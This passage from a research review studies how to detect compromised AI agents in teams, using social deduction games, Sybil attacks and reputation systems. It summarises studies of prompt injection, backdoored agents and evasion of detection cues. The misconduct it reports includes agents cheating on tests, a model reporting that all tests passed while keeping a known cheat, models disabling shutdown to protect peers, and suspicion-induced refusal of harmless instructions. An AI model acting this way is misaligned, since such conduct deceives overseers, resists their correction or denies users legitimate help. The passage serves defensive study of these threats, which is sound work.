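Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how well suspicion prevents attacks and how often it makes agents refuse harmless instructions. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction, which it might pass on to the others. The attack succeeded if an agent told the laboratory's robot to mix chemicals that would explode. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how many the agents followed.

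Without a defence, the laboratory survived 76.7% of attacks, and the agents followed 87.1% of harmless instructions. Warning the agents about suspicious messages raised survival to 87.2%, but they then followed only 52.3% of harmless instructions. When they were also told to stop malicious instructions from spreading, survival was 87.8% and they followed 60.7% of harmless instructions. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reacted most strongly. With that model, the laboratory survived every attack under either warning, but the second warning cut acceptance of harmless instructions from 91.7% to 16.7%.

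Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. If there is one attack for every 1,000 harmless but unusual requests, and both results hold in that setting, the simpler warning causes about 3,300 refusals for each explosion it prevents. A chemistry laboratory might accept that rate, but a team whose worst possible accident is a misfiled document should not.

Defences need not make agents reject more harmless instructions. Peigné and colleagues also tried "vaccines", false memories of receiving a malicious request and handling it safely. When the memory included alerting other agents, survival rose to 90.0% and acceptance of harmless instructions stayed about the same, at 87.6%. An example of an attack may help an agent recognise one without making it wary of everything unusual. The evidence is limited because the experiment used fairly simple attacks and five OpenAI models,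 the newest from August 2024, and because following six odd requests is a crude measure of teamwork.

### Do models report each other?

Other agents may be the first to notice that something is wrong, but an operator can't assess a suspicion until someone reports it. Werewolf players accuse each other to win, whereas an agent writing code usually has no such incentive.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams coding tasks that no agent could complete honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth that followed a script. In a third of the teams, the fourth agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated on its own faulty test and that "everyone does it". The researchers checked whether the other agents mentioned this to the user in their final reports,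 although they were not asked to or rewarded for doing so.

About 30% of the agents reported the cheating. The two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reported it in 87% to 97% of cases, and the other five models did so in 0% to 20%. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so it could not report the cheating. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat made no reliable difference.

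The Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated, and an agent that has faked its own result may be less likely to report another agent's. Some agents took the confession as an example to follow. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 78% cheated when the fourth agent stayed silent and 98% cheated when it confessed.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found much more reporting. In its tests, a teammate falsifies or hides a result and asks the model to go along with it. The model should tell the person accountable for the result. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored 100%, and the two weakest of the 18 models scored 56% and 38%.

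The choice of models alone doesn't explain the difference. Kimi K3 scored 94% in Wu and colleagues' tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82%, yet both belong to the group that reported at most 20% of the time in Ozer and colleagues' experiment. The most likely explanation is that a model has to respond when a teammate asks it to join in, whereas Ozer and colleagues' agents could finish their own work without mentioning the confession. If so, a compromised agent that leaves other agents alone is less likely to be reported than one that tries to recruit them.

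Even strong models can leave misconduct in place when nobody draws attention to it. Wu and colleagues also had models take over work in which a weaker model had already cheated. The flagship models failed 56 of 165 such coding tasks, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised that a test was wrong, kept the line the earlier model had written to get past it, and reported that all tests passed.

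Asking agents directly may help. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small exploratory experiment in which an auditor asked agents running on GPT-6-Luna whether their partner had sent its complete log. The partner had not, and it would lose ten points if the agent said so. No agent lied to protect its partner, even though colluding agents had accepted results without the log in 50 of 60 cases.

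Models might be less willing to expose a peer when the peer stands to lose more than points. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would disobey its instructions in order to protect another model. Their methods included disabling shutdown processes. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Wu and colleagues note that METR, which published the Hugging Face investigation, partly attributed the agents' participation in that attack to an inclination to help their peers.

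These experiments measure missed reports better than false ones. Ozer and colleagues looked for reports only in teams where the fourth agent had confessed, and Wu and colleagues' reporting scores come from tasks where a teammate has misbehaved. A model that accused every teammate could do well in both. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) sets a better standard for its bystander, an ordinary engineer in a team's chat channel, who must help with the project, speak up about clear collusion and avoid accusing colleagues who are only discussing their work.

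False reports can also be deliberate. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, put equal numbers of good and bad agents into three competitive settings: social media marketing, rival chatbots and a shared fishery. Any agent could report rule-breaking, and in the simplest version a report immediately removed its target. Some of the bad agents were models trained on bad medical advice or insecure code, neither of which involves reporting. These models still filed false reports against their competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Their reports in the fishery were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

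Ye and Steinhardt's best remedy tracks how reliable each agent has been and penalises each repeated false report more heavily. It wrongly removes half as many good agents as the simplest version while removing the same share of bad ones. That is a large improvement when half of the agents are bad, but for the company with ten compromised agents in 10,000, halving the detector's false-positive rate would raise its precision only from 1.8% to 3.5%.

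## How does a compromised agent differ from a player dealt a traitor's role?

A werewolf learns its role when the game starts, along with how to win and usually who its partner is, and from then on it has to lie to survive. Honest players therefore look for false alibis and for votes that protect a partner. A compromised agent may have no partner and no need to lie, and it may not know that it is working against its team.

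In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game much like Among Us, in which the crewmates are Geese and the impostors are Ducks. A Duck's prompt gives its role, its objective and the names of any fellow Ducks. It also includes advice on how to deceive: get away from the body, mix real information with careful omissions, and speak up when accused. The rules permit this deception, and every Goose expects it.

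### Five kinds of compromise

Few compromised agents are in a Duck's position. In the table, an agent "knows" a fact if it can state the fact or use it in its reasoning.

| | Does it know it is working against the team? | Does it have allies? | Does it need to lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traitor in a game | Yes | Often, and it knows who they are | Yes |
| Planted agent | Usually | Possibly | Only to avoid discovery |
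| Hijacked agent | Unclear | An attacker outside the team | Only if the attacker's instructions require it |
| Infected agent | No | It helps an attacker without knowing it | No |
| Backdoored agent | Probably not before the trigger appears | Possibly other copies of the same model | Not before the trigger appears |
| Agent with a wrong goal | Depends on how it got the goal | Usually not | Only if others would object to the goal |

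A planted agent is the most like a werewolf, since someone put it in the team to do harm, but it doesn't have to behave like one. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI teams, creates a compromised agent by adding malicious instructions to one agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it works under. In one version, the agent gives wrong answers, misuses its tools or fills the conversation with noise. It doesn't try to persuade anyone and has no cover story for a player to detect, so the other agents might reasonably conclude that it is broken.

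A hijacked agent is honest until it reads an attacker's instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people hid instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents read while working. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt, because contestants could read the conversation up to the attack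 and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

The hijacked agent conceals something from its user, but the attacker chose what to conceal. The competition doesn't show whether the agents recognised the instructions as hostile or took them for part of the job. The agent's messages from before the hijacking contain no trace of a hidden goal, because it didn't have one when it wrote them. A Werewolf player can look for clues in everything a suspect has said since the first night, because a werewolf has that role from the start.

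An infected agent has less to hide than a player dealt a traitor's role, because it passes on a false claim that another agent has persuaded it to accept. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines an infected agent as one outside the attacker's direct control that resisted the attack at first and later gave in. Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for one round and then compared two defences. By the third round, attacks on agents' memories succeeded 11% more often when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents. For attacks through agents' tools, the figure was 30%.

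In Werewolf, a villager whom a werewolf has talked into voting against the Seer is still a villager, and anyone who accuses her of being a werewolf is wrong. In an AI team, an agent misled by an attacker is infected and spreads the attack, so the operator needs to find it. Finding it also helps locate the attacker, which Zhou and colleagues point out is much more likely to be among an infected agent's neighbours. Their defence tries to distinguish attackers from infected agents so that it can replace the attackers but only correct the infected agents' replies.

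A backdoored agent behaves normally until a particular word or situation triggers its hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an early demonstration called BadAgent, in which researchers trained three small models on partly poisoned data. When the trigger appeared in a request or on a web page, the agents took actions such as downloading malicious software or buying a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, and the agents never took the hidden actions when the trigger was absent. Further training on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%. The researchers poisoned half of the task training data in the main experiments, so the results give little evidence of how easily a small amount of poisoned data could create such a backdoor.

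Observing such an agent before the trigger appears doesn't help traitor inference, because an honest agent would be just as likely to do everything it does. Questioning it may not help either. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) put backdoors in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, explained to them what a backdoor is, and asked them to guess their own triggers. Both models scored zero on how many words their guesses shared with the real trigger. After extra training on examples in reverse order, with the response before the prompt, the best of 200 guesses scored only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, out of 1.

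Training can remove this ignorance. When Shen and colleagues then rewarded guesses that set off the bad behaviour, the models abruptly began to name their triggers. Earlier research had found that training on reversed examples also worked for larger models with simpler backdoors. A player dealt the werewolf role needs no such training, because players learn their roles at the start of the game.

An agent with a wrong goal may know its goal and see nothing wrong with it. For example, a coding agent that learned in training to care only about passing tests might openly report rewriting a test to make the code pass. It would need to lie only if it expected someone to object.

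### Acts that only a traitor can commit

The rules of these games also create evidence. Only Ducks can kill, so a Goose that sees Bob kill someone knows that Bob is a Duck, whatever it thought of him before. In Avalon, only spies can make a mission fail. When the rules allow only traitors to take an action, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and seeing a player take that action once proves that the player is a traitor.

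Players also know what each role wants, which helps them interpret actions that any role could take. A vote to save someone who turns out to be a werewolf looks bad because werewolves want to keep each other alive. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, a role that traditionally wins if the village votes it out. One of the models, DeepSeek, learned to look suspicious without appearing to do so on purpose. With a Jester in the game, suspicious behaviour no longer points only to the werewolves, and a villager who acts on it may help the Jester win.

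In an AI team, there are few actions that only a compromised agent can take. In the software team from the first section, the agent that approves changes has permission to approve bad ones, and an honest agent may have good reason to delete files or install a new component. An operator can create something like a rule of Avalon by forbidding certain actions, such as reading the payroll. But an honest agent might open the payroll file by mistake, so an attempt to read it doesn't prove that the agent is compromised.

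Even a modest rate of honest mistakes makes failed missions much weaker evidence. In the Avalon puzzle, two failed missions proved that Eve, who was on neither, was not one of the two spies. If each honest player on a mission accidentally makes it fail 10% of the time, and everything else stays the same, the probability that Eve is a spy rises from zero to 18%. With a 30% accident rate, it is 32%, not far below the 40% she started with, and the other four players are at 42% each. At that rate, the players learn almost nothing from the two failures, although they still know exactly how many spies there are.

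### How often honest agents get things wrong

Yuan and colleagues measured honest mistakes directly. They ran 270 games of QUACK, each with five Geese and one Duck, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The players moved between ten rooms and saw only what was near them. When someone reported a body or called a meeting, they discussed what they had seen. A language model extracted every checkable claim from the discussions, and a program compared each claim with the game's log. A person reviewed 200 of the results and found 199 correct.

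The Geese have no reason to lie about where they have been, but 15.1% of their checkable claims about where someone was, or whom they had seen, contradicted the log. One Goose described watching a player leave a room after that player was already dead. Another 11.5% of accusations were unsupported, meaning the accuser had seen nothing relevant and nobody else had named the suspect earlier in the meeting. According to the results, these figures cover all three models, although the paper's abstract attributes them to the strongest agent. GPT-5.5, whose Geese won most often, did slightly worse, at 16.4% and 12.1%.

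Ducks' claims were slightly less accurate than Geese's. Of all checkable claims, including those about tasks and routes, 62.6% of the Ducks' were true, compared with 76.8% of the Geese's. A Duck's claim was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be false as a Goose's. Players can't check claims against the log, but a Goose who could would start out 20% suspicious of each of the other five players, and one false claim would raise this to 29%. Three false claims in a row would raise it above 50%, assuming that a player's errors are independent, whereas seeing the player kill someone would raise it to 100%.

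The gap also depends on which models are playing. It shrank to four percentage points when Gemini played the Geese and Claude the Duck. When Claude played the Geese and Gemini the Duck, only 52% of the Geese's claims were true, a lower rate than GPT-5.5 had as a Duck in any of its games. A player that learned how many errors to expect from honest members of one group would misjudge honest members of another.

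These error rates are uncertain. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to extract the claims. When they used Claude Opus 4.7 instead on the same 30 games, the Geese's rate of false claims about places and sightings rose from 12.4% to 21.4%, but the rate of unsupported accusations hardly changed.

Many accusations also spread from one player to another. In 43.4% of accusations, the accuser had no first-hand evidence, but someone else had already named the suspect in the same meeting. Honest players have to rely on each other's reports because nobody sees the whole map. Repeating a false accusation is therefore normal for an honest player, though an infected agent does it too.

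Lee and colleagues, who had agents discard their neighbours' worst answers, distinguish two kinds of unreliable agent. A faulty agent follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because of errors, uncertainty or limited ability. An adversarial agent breaks the protocol, for example by sending different answers to different neighbours. Lee and colleagues say the other agents cannot tell the two kinds apart.

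They also describe faulty agents as "temporary" Byzantine agents, since an honest agent may correct itself after seeing better answers. This suggests testing a suspect by showing it the right answer and seeing whether it improves. But with every agent connected to every other, the weaker honest agents' accuracy on mathematics problems rose only from 26% to 34%. They still got about two thirds of the problems wrong, so an operator who treated uncorrected errors as a sign of sabotage would often accuse honest agents.

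The distinction doesn't separate compromised agents from the rest, either. An infected agent follows the protocol and passes on wrong answers, so it counts as faulty, even though an attacker caused its errors. A backdoored agent counts as reliable until its trigger appears.

Honest agents can also mislead each other without making a mistake. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.4 gather resources in a simulation whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived others in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. If that pattern holds elsewhere, catching an agent in a deception is weak evidence of whose side it is on.

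Researchers disagree about how deliberate such deception is. *When Agents Lie* reports that when agents departed from their announced actions, they had usually written the change into their private plans beforehand. This was true of more than 90% of cases in the games with the most deception. Shi and colleagues designed their simulation to test whether results like this come from the models or from the experimental setup.

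### A traitor in a trusted role

The Werewolf experiment by Fauchard and colleagues comes closest to putting a compromised agent inside a social deduction game. Each game had eight players: two werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. One player kept its role but was given a new goal, which was either selfish (only to stay alive) or sabotage (to make its own team lose). The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of goal, role and model, using Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. They ensured that the altered player survived the first night.

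When players had ordinary goals, the village won 70.75% of games on average. A selfish player on the village's side lowered the win rate by 13.75 percentage points on average, and by 37 points in the worst case. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and village role, the Doctor running on Qwen, produced a statistically significant drop, so most of the drops could be due to chance. Selfish players also did not survive significantly more often.

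Sabotage did more damage, significantly lowering the village's win rate for every model and every village role. A sabotaging Villager, which has no special powers, cut Qwen's village win rate from 70% to 33%. A sabotaging Seer was the most harmful and caused the 57-point fall mentioned earlier. It could first win trust by reporting real investigation results, then invent results that incriminated innocent players.

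None of the acts that prove guilt in Werewolf or Among Us would expose such a Seer. It cannot kill anyone at night, and another Seer who investigated it would learn that it is not a werewolf. The rules protect it, because a player who proves they are the Seer gains the village's confidence.

Fauchard and colleagues then looked for traces of the altered goals. They converted the players' private reasoning into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and had an algorithm sort these into three groups without telling it which player had which goal. The groups mostly matched the three goals, but the werewolves' ordinary and selfish goals were hard to separate, since a werewolf that wants to survive to the end also needs its team to win. When the researchers did the same with players' public statements, those from players with different goals overlapped heavily. How often players spoke didn't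 reveal their goals either.

Their secret actions were more informative. Saboteurs voted very differently from honest players in the same role, but votes stay secret in this version of the game. Selfish Doctors protected themselves far more often than honest ones. With Qwen, the rates were 38% and 5.7%, so self-protection was nearly seven times as likely from a selfish Doctor. That is much stronger evidence than a false claim in QUACK. The other players never see whom the Doctor protects, but an operator who logs every action would see the equivalent.

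The other players cast about as many votes against altered players as against ordinary ones. Twice a day, the researchers asked each player whether anyone was a "Rogue", meaning someone whose real goal differed from the usual goal of their role. Players with unaltered goals answered "None" more than 90% of the time, for every model, role and goal. The question included the exact number of werewolves but no indication of how many Rogues to expect, so the players had to decide whether there was a traitor at all, as an operator does. "None" is a sensible answer for someone who thinks Rogues are rare. The players missed nearly all the Rogues, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better if they had known that one was probably present.

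Public speech carried some information. Across all four models, honest Seers revealed their role in 36% of their statements, selfish Seers in 20% and sabotaging Seers in 22%. Fauchard and colleagues warn that these counts are rough and useful only for comparison. The counts suggest a difference that sorting statements by overall meaning missed, although another player could learn very little from a single statement.

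The clear separation in private reasoning should also be interpreted with care, because players often restated their goals there. One selfish Villager began, "My sole objective is survival." An honest one began by saying that its objective was to uncover the werewolves and protect the village. An algorithm could sort these players by their opening sentences without detecting any difference in how they reasoned about the game. Removing such sentences and sorting again would show how much of the separation remains.

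The players could restate their goals because a prompt had spelled them out. In that way they are more like a werewolf, or a planted agent, than an agent whose goal came from training. The experiment supports the claim that a traitor can hide behind an honest role even among players who expect deception, and that its messages may give it away less than its actions do. It is much weaker evidence about agents that don't know they are compromised, whose private reasoning may contain no hostile goal. But such agents may also be more open about what they are doing, since they don't know they have anything to hide.

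## What happens when members come and go and the adversary adapts?

Nobody can join a game of Werewolf halfway through, and players who are voted out stay out. A company that runs its own team of seven agents can enforce the same rules because it decides which agents take part. But some agents work in open networks, where anyone can add an agent and an agent can leave and return under a new name. Open membership weakens both majority votes and reputations.

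### One party with many names

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* considers large computer networks that guard against faulty or hostile machines by giving the same task to several machines. This works only if different parties control the machines, but a member of the network sees only the identities under which the others send messages, not who controls them. In a Sybil attack, one party presents many identities and so gains far more influence than a single party should have.

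If one of seven agents is compromised, the six honest agents can outvote it. But if the compromised agent registers six more identities, it has seven of the 13 votes and wins every majority vote, even though six of the seven original agents are still honest.

Extra identities also produce false corroboration. In the Among Us example, Red started with a 33% suspicion of each of the other players. Suppose a traitor is twice as likely as an honest player to be accused. Three independent accusers would then raise Red's suspicion of Blue to 80%. If one party controls all three accusers, they provide only one accusation's worth of evidence, and Red's suspicion should rise only to 50%.

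A network can try to limit extra identities by making each one prove that it has its own resources, for example by requiring every newcomer to solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer fully occupied for a minute. Douceur proves that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can still present ten identities. The network must also send the puzzles to everyone at the same moment, or the attacker can solve them one after another and present as many identities as it likes. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers has a similar weakness. If three vouchers are enough, three dishonest identities can vouch for an unlimited number of others.

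According to Douceur, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only φ/g of faulty parties if each of those parties can present g identities. The limit of one third from the Byzantine generals problem would become one in 30 if each attacker had ten identities. (It is about one in 21 if the total also includes the extra identities.)

These results apply where no trusted authority checks that each identity belongs to a different party. The company with its own seven agents is such an authority, so its team resembles a game in this respect. But Douceur warns that designers can rely on an authority without giving it much thought, for example when their system identifies machines by internet addresses that another organisation assigns.

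### Leaving a bad reputation behind

Reputation should help where votes fail, because a new identity has no good record to rely on. But it also has no bad record, and *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the consequences.

In the model, community members meet in random pairs each period, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A member who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After each period, a share α of the members leaves for good, and the same number of new people arrive.

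If names are permanent, everyone keeps cooperating under the rule that members cheat only those who broke the rule in the previous period. If members can change names freely, the rule fails, because a member can cheat, take a new name and meet the next partner as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick solve this by making newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A veteran who cheats another veteran and takes a new name then has to go through this again.

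This treats genuine newcomers badly, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large community where members occasionally make mistakes. The highest average payoff it can sustain is

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 when names are permanent. If 10% of members leave each period, free name changes cost the community about 5% of the value of full cooperation. If 25% leave, they cost about 14%.

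The same problem affects traitor inference. Suppose that each week an online marketplace gains 90 honest newcomers and bans 10 compromised agents, all of which return under new names. Every apparent newcomer then has a blank record and a 10% chance of being an agent the marketplace just banned. Players in Werewolf also start with blank records, but none of them can be a werewolf whom the village eliminated earlier in the game.

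Friedman and Resnick suggest charging an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest members who are poor. They prefer a system in which a trusted intermediary gives each person one lifetime identifier per community, and encryption prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. This solves the problem by bringing back an authority that can tell people apart. The members they describe also behave well because they value their future in the community, so a saboteur who needs to do damage only once might willingly pay the dues.

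### An open registry of AI agents

Both problems have appeared in a real registry. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation controls. Anyone can register an agent, almost anyone can rate it, and other agents can check its reputation before paying it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the records on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until 13 May. By then people had registered more than 170,000 agents and submitted over 150,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

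The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can do so through a new account. A rating typically cost between about a quarter of a cent and five and a half cents. For ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, one top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score to 90. One rating can also ruin an agent's score, because the registry's own summary is a plain average of ratings with almost no limit on their values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its score to zero.

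One test for Sybil attacks flags reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. It flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source of funds doesn't prove a shared owner, and without a list of the true owners nobody can calculate the test's false-positive rate. But the largest groups also reviewed many agents one after another, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent customers.

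Removing the flagged ratings would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base with no ratings. For agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ones had typically raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by nine on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether the manipulation cost anyone money.

One recommendation is to tie each rating to a real payment or task, and to limit the influence of each funding source instead of each account. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a limit on the trust that honest agents extend to a whole region of the network. An attacker who creates a thousand new identities in its own region would gain no extra trust, because they all share the same limit. Like the Byzantine generals' majority rule, this limit contains the damage without anyone identifying the traitor.

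Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that a member count can be misleading. The security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and that nothing limited how fast someone could register more. A Wiz researcher told Fortune (2026) that he could have registered a million in minutes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts only about 185,000 agents that posted or commented.

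Some owners clearly coordinated their agents, though owning 88 agents isn't an attack in itself. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found one message, an instruction to create a digital token, posted 2,411 times under 136 names. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, and that their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. The platform could intervene because it controlled the accounts, but participants in an open blockchain have no such control over each other.

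### Months of good behaviour

Games are also short. A werewolf has to kill on the first night, whereas a compromised agent in a company might do nothing harmful for months. Chu describes how a malicious document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests for harm that develops across sessions.

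A long record can help the defenders. Suppose a weekly audit finds a small irregularity in an honest agent's work 10% of the time and in a compromised agent's work 20% of the time. One irregularity only doubles the odds that the agent is compromised. But ten in 50 weeks, typical of a compromised agent, multiply the odds by about nine, while five, typical of an honest agent, divide them by about six. A game of three or four rounds would end long before such a weak signal became useful.

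The calculation assumes that the compromised agent reveals itself at a steady rate. Suppose instead that two in seven agents are compromised, and that half of those misbehave within six months while the rest wait for a better opportunity. After six clean months, the probability that an agent is compromised falls from 28.6% to 16.7%. It then stays at 16.7% however many clean months follow, because the waiting agents behave exactly like honest ones.

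A record can also remain in place after the agent behind it changes. An attacker can hijack an agent that has worked honestly for years. In ERC-8004, each identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the buyer gets the ratings attached to it.

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) gave Avalon players a memory that lasts from one game to the next. The study covers 188 games among GPT-5.1 agents. In the longest series, the same five agents played 50 games, with two traitors in each. After every game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote observations about each other that they could read in later games.

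The agents did form reputations. They described Alice as "straightforward" 29 times and Charlie as "subtle" 38 times, and they referred to earlier games 105 times when discussing what to do. By game 20, Alice and Diana had been described favourably most often, and Bob and Eve least often. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana together got 150 places on mission teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The difference was still 38% when Ellawela excluded leaders choosing themselves.

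These reputations were poor evidence of who was a traitor. The game assigned new roles at random each time, so the other agents couldn't infer Alice's next role from her good reputation. Some agents noticed this, including Bob, who warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

Memory could still help if players learned how each of the others behaves as a traitor. In the post-game notes, the others called Bob straightforward 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. But they already knew his role when they wrote the notes, so they may have fitted the description to the role. A better test is whether memory helps the good side win. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, using groups of five to ten. The traitors won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. This is consistent with memory helping the good side, but the difference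 is not statistically significant.

The traitors built trust within a single game by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging later ones. They did this in 9 of the 12 games in which Ellawela set the model to reason at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. The study doesn't show them behaving well in one game to exploit their reputation in the next, and they had little reason to, since their roles would probably have changed by then. A compromised agent in a company can keep the same hidden goal from one task to the next, and its role isn't revealed at regular intervals.

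### When traitors learn what gives them away

An adversary that keeps coming back can also find out how the defenders recognise it. Suppose that in a game with two traitors among seven players, 60% of traitors hesitate before voting but only 10% of honest players do. An outside observer who sees someone hesitate should become more suspicious:

P(traitor | hesitates) = (0.6 × 2/7) / (0.6 × 2/7 + 0.1 × 5/7) = 71%

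Suspicion of the player was 29% before the player hesitated. If the traitors learn that hesitation raises suspicion and train themselves to hesitate only 10% of the time, they will hesitate as often as loyal players do. Seeing a player hesitate then leaves suspicion at 29%.

An observer who hasn't noticed the change does worse than one who ignores hesitation. The first observer still gives a hesitating player a 71% chance of being a traitor and a prompt voter 15%, when the correct figure is 29% for both. If the traitors stop hesitating altogether, only honest players hesitate, so that observer will accuse only innocent people.

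Defences that worked against fixed attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them. How quickly a cue stops working depends largely on how much the adversary loses by dropping it. Hesitating doesn't help a traitor, so a traitor loses very little by stopping. Li's study of Moltbook relies on a similar cue. The software behind many of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so Li treated irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. By this measure, 55% of the accounts with at least five posts showed human influence and 15% appeared to be autonomous. Those may be reasonable estimates if people weren't trying to evade the test, but anyone who wants to pass for an autonomous agent can post on a timer.

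Other cues come from the harm itself. An agent that wants to steal payroll data has to read it. In Avalon, if the traitors never sabotage a mission, the good side completes three, and the traitors can then win only by guessing which player is Merlin, who knows their identities. They can suppress the cue for a while by letting one or two missions succeed, but this uses up missions they could have sabotaged.

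Suppose each harmful act has a 20% chance of exposing the agent, and exposure means permanent removal. On average, the agent gets away with four harmful acts before one exposes it. Waiting a month between acts spreads the damage out but doesn't change that average. If new identities are free, however, the agent can return after each removal and get away with another four on average. Even a cue that the adversary can't drop is therefore much less useful when membership is open.

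The adversary may also be able to choose harm that looks accidental, such as introducing ordinary-looking bugs instead of copying payroll data. Even if the compromised agent doesn't adapt, the attacker behind it can study which messages got through and write better ones.

### Does self-play prepare players for this?

Opponents in games can adapt too. In self-play, a model trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so both sides keep improving. If the honest players learn to catch traitors who hesitate, the traitors start losing and learn not to hesitate, and the honest players have to find another cue. Cues that traitors can easily drop should stop working during training, so the honest players would come to rely on cues that traitors can't easily avoid. That would prepare them for a real adversary better than training against one fixed opponent, as He and colleagues did.

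Game theory makes this reply more precise. Suppose a saboteur will tamper with one of two files, and a guard has time to check only one. If the guard always checks file A, the saboteur's best response, meaning its most successful strategy against the guard's, is to tamper with file B, which always succeeds. If the guard tosses a coin, the saboteur succeeds half the time whichever file it picks. When both toss a coin, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

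A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent can gain by playing the best response to it than by playing in equilibrium. For the guard who always checks file A, it is 50 percentage points, since the saboteur can succeed 100% of the time instead of 50%. A guard who checks file A 70% of the time has an exploitability of 20 points, and one who tosses a coin has an exploitability of zero. Self-play is meant to reduce exploitability. In a two-sided game like this one, if a player's exploitability is zero, an opponent gains no advantage from knowing its strategy.

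Social deduction games make that harder. They have more than two players, and an honest player trained with copies of itself may depend on habits that other honest players don't share. Players can also say anything, so researchers can't work through every possible lie to find the best response. They can train an attacker and see how well it does, but a better attacker might do more damage.

A more basic limit is that even perfect training covers only the options the game's designer included. Suppose the designer left out a third file, C. The guard who tosses a coin between A and B never checks C, so a saboteur who can reach C succeeds every time. A guard who knew about all three files could hold the saboteur to two successes in three. The coin-tossing strategy therefore has an exploitability of zero in the two-file game and 33 percentage points in the three-file game.

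Self-play makes a player robust only to actions that the game allows. It may well teach villagers to distrust smooth talkers and to watch how people vote. But a werewolf can't register six extra villagers, wait three months before its first kill or buy a trusted Seer's identity, so villagers never learn to handle an adversary that can.

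## Does catching liars in games predict catching them elsewhere among people?

Psychologists have faced a similar question about lie detection. Much of what they know about it comes from laboratories, where a researcher asks students to lie and other people try to spot the lies. Critics, including some legal professionals, have long doubted that the results apply to people with something to lose.

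### How well people detect lies

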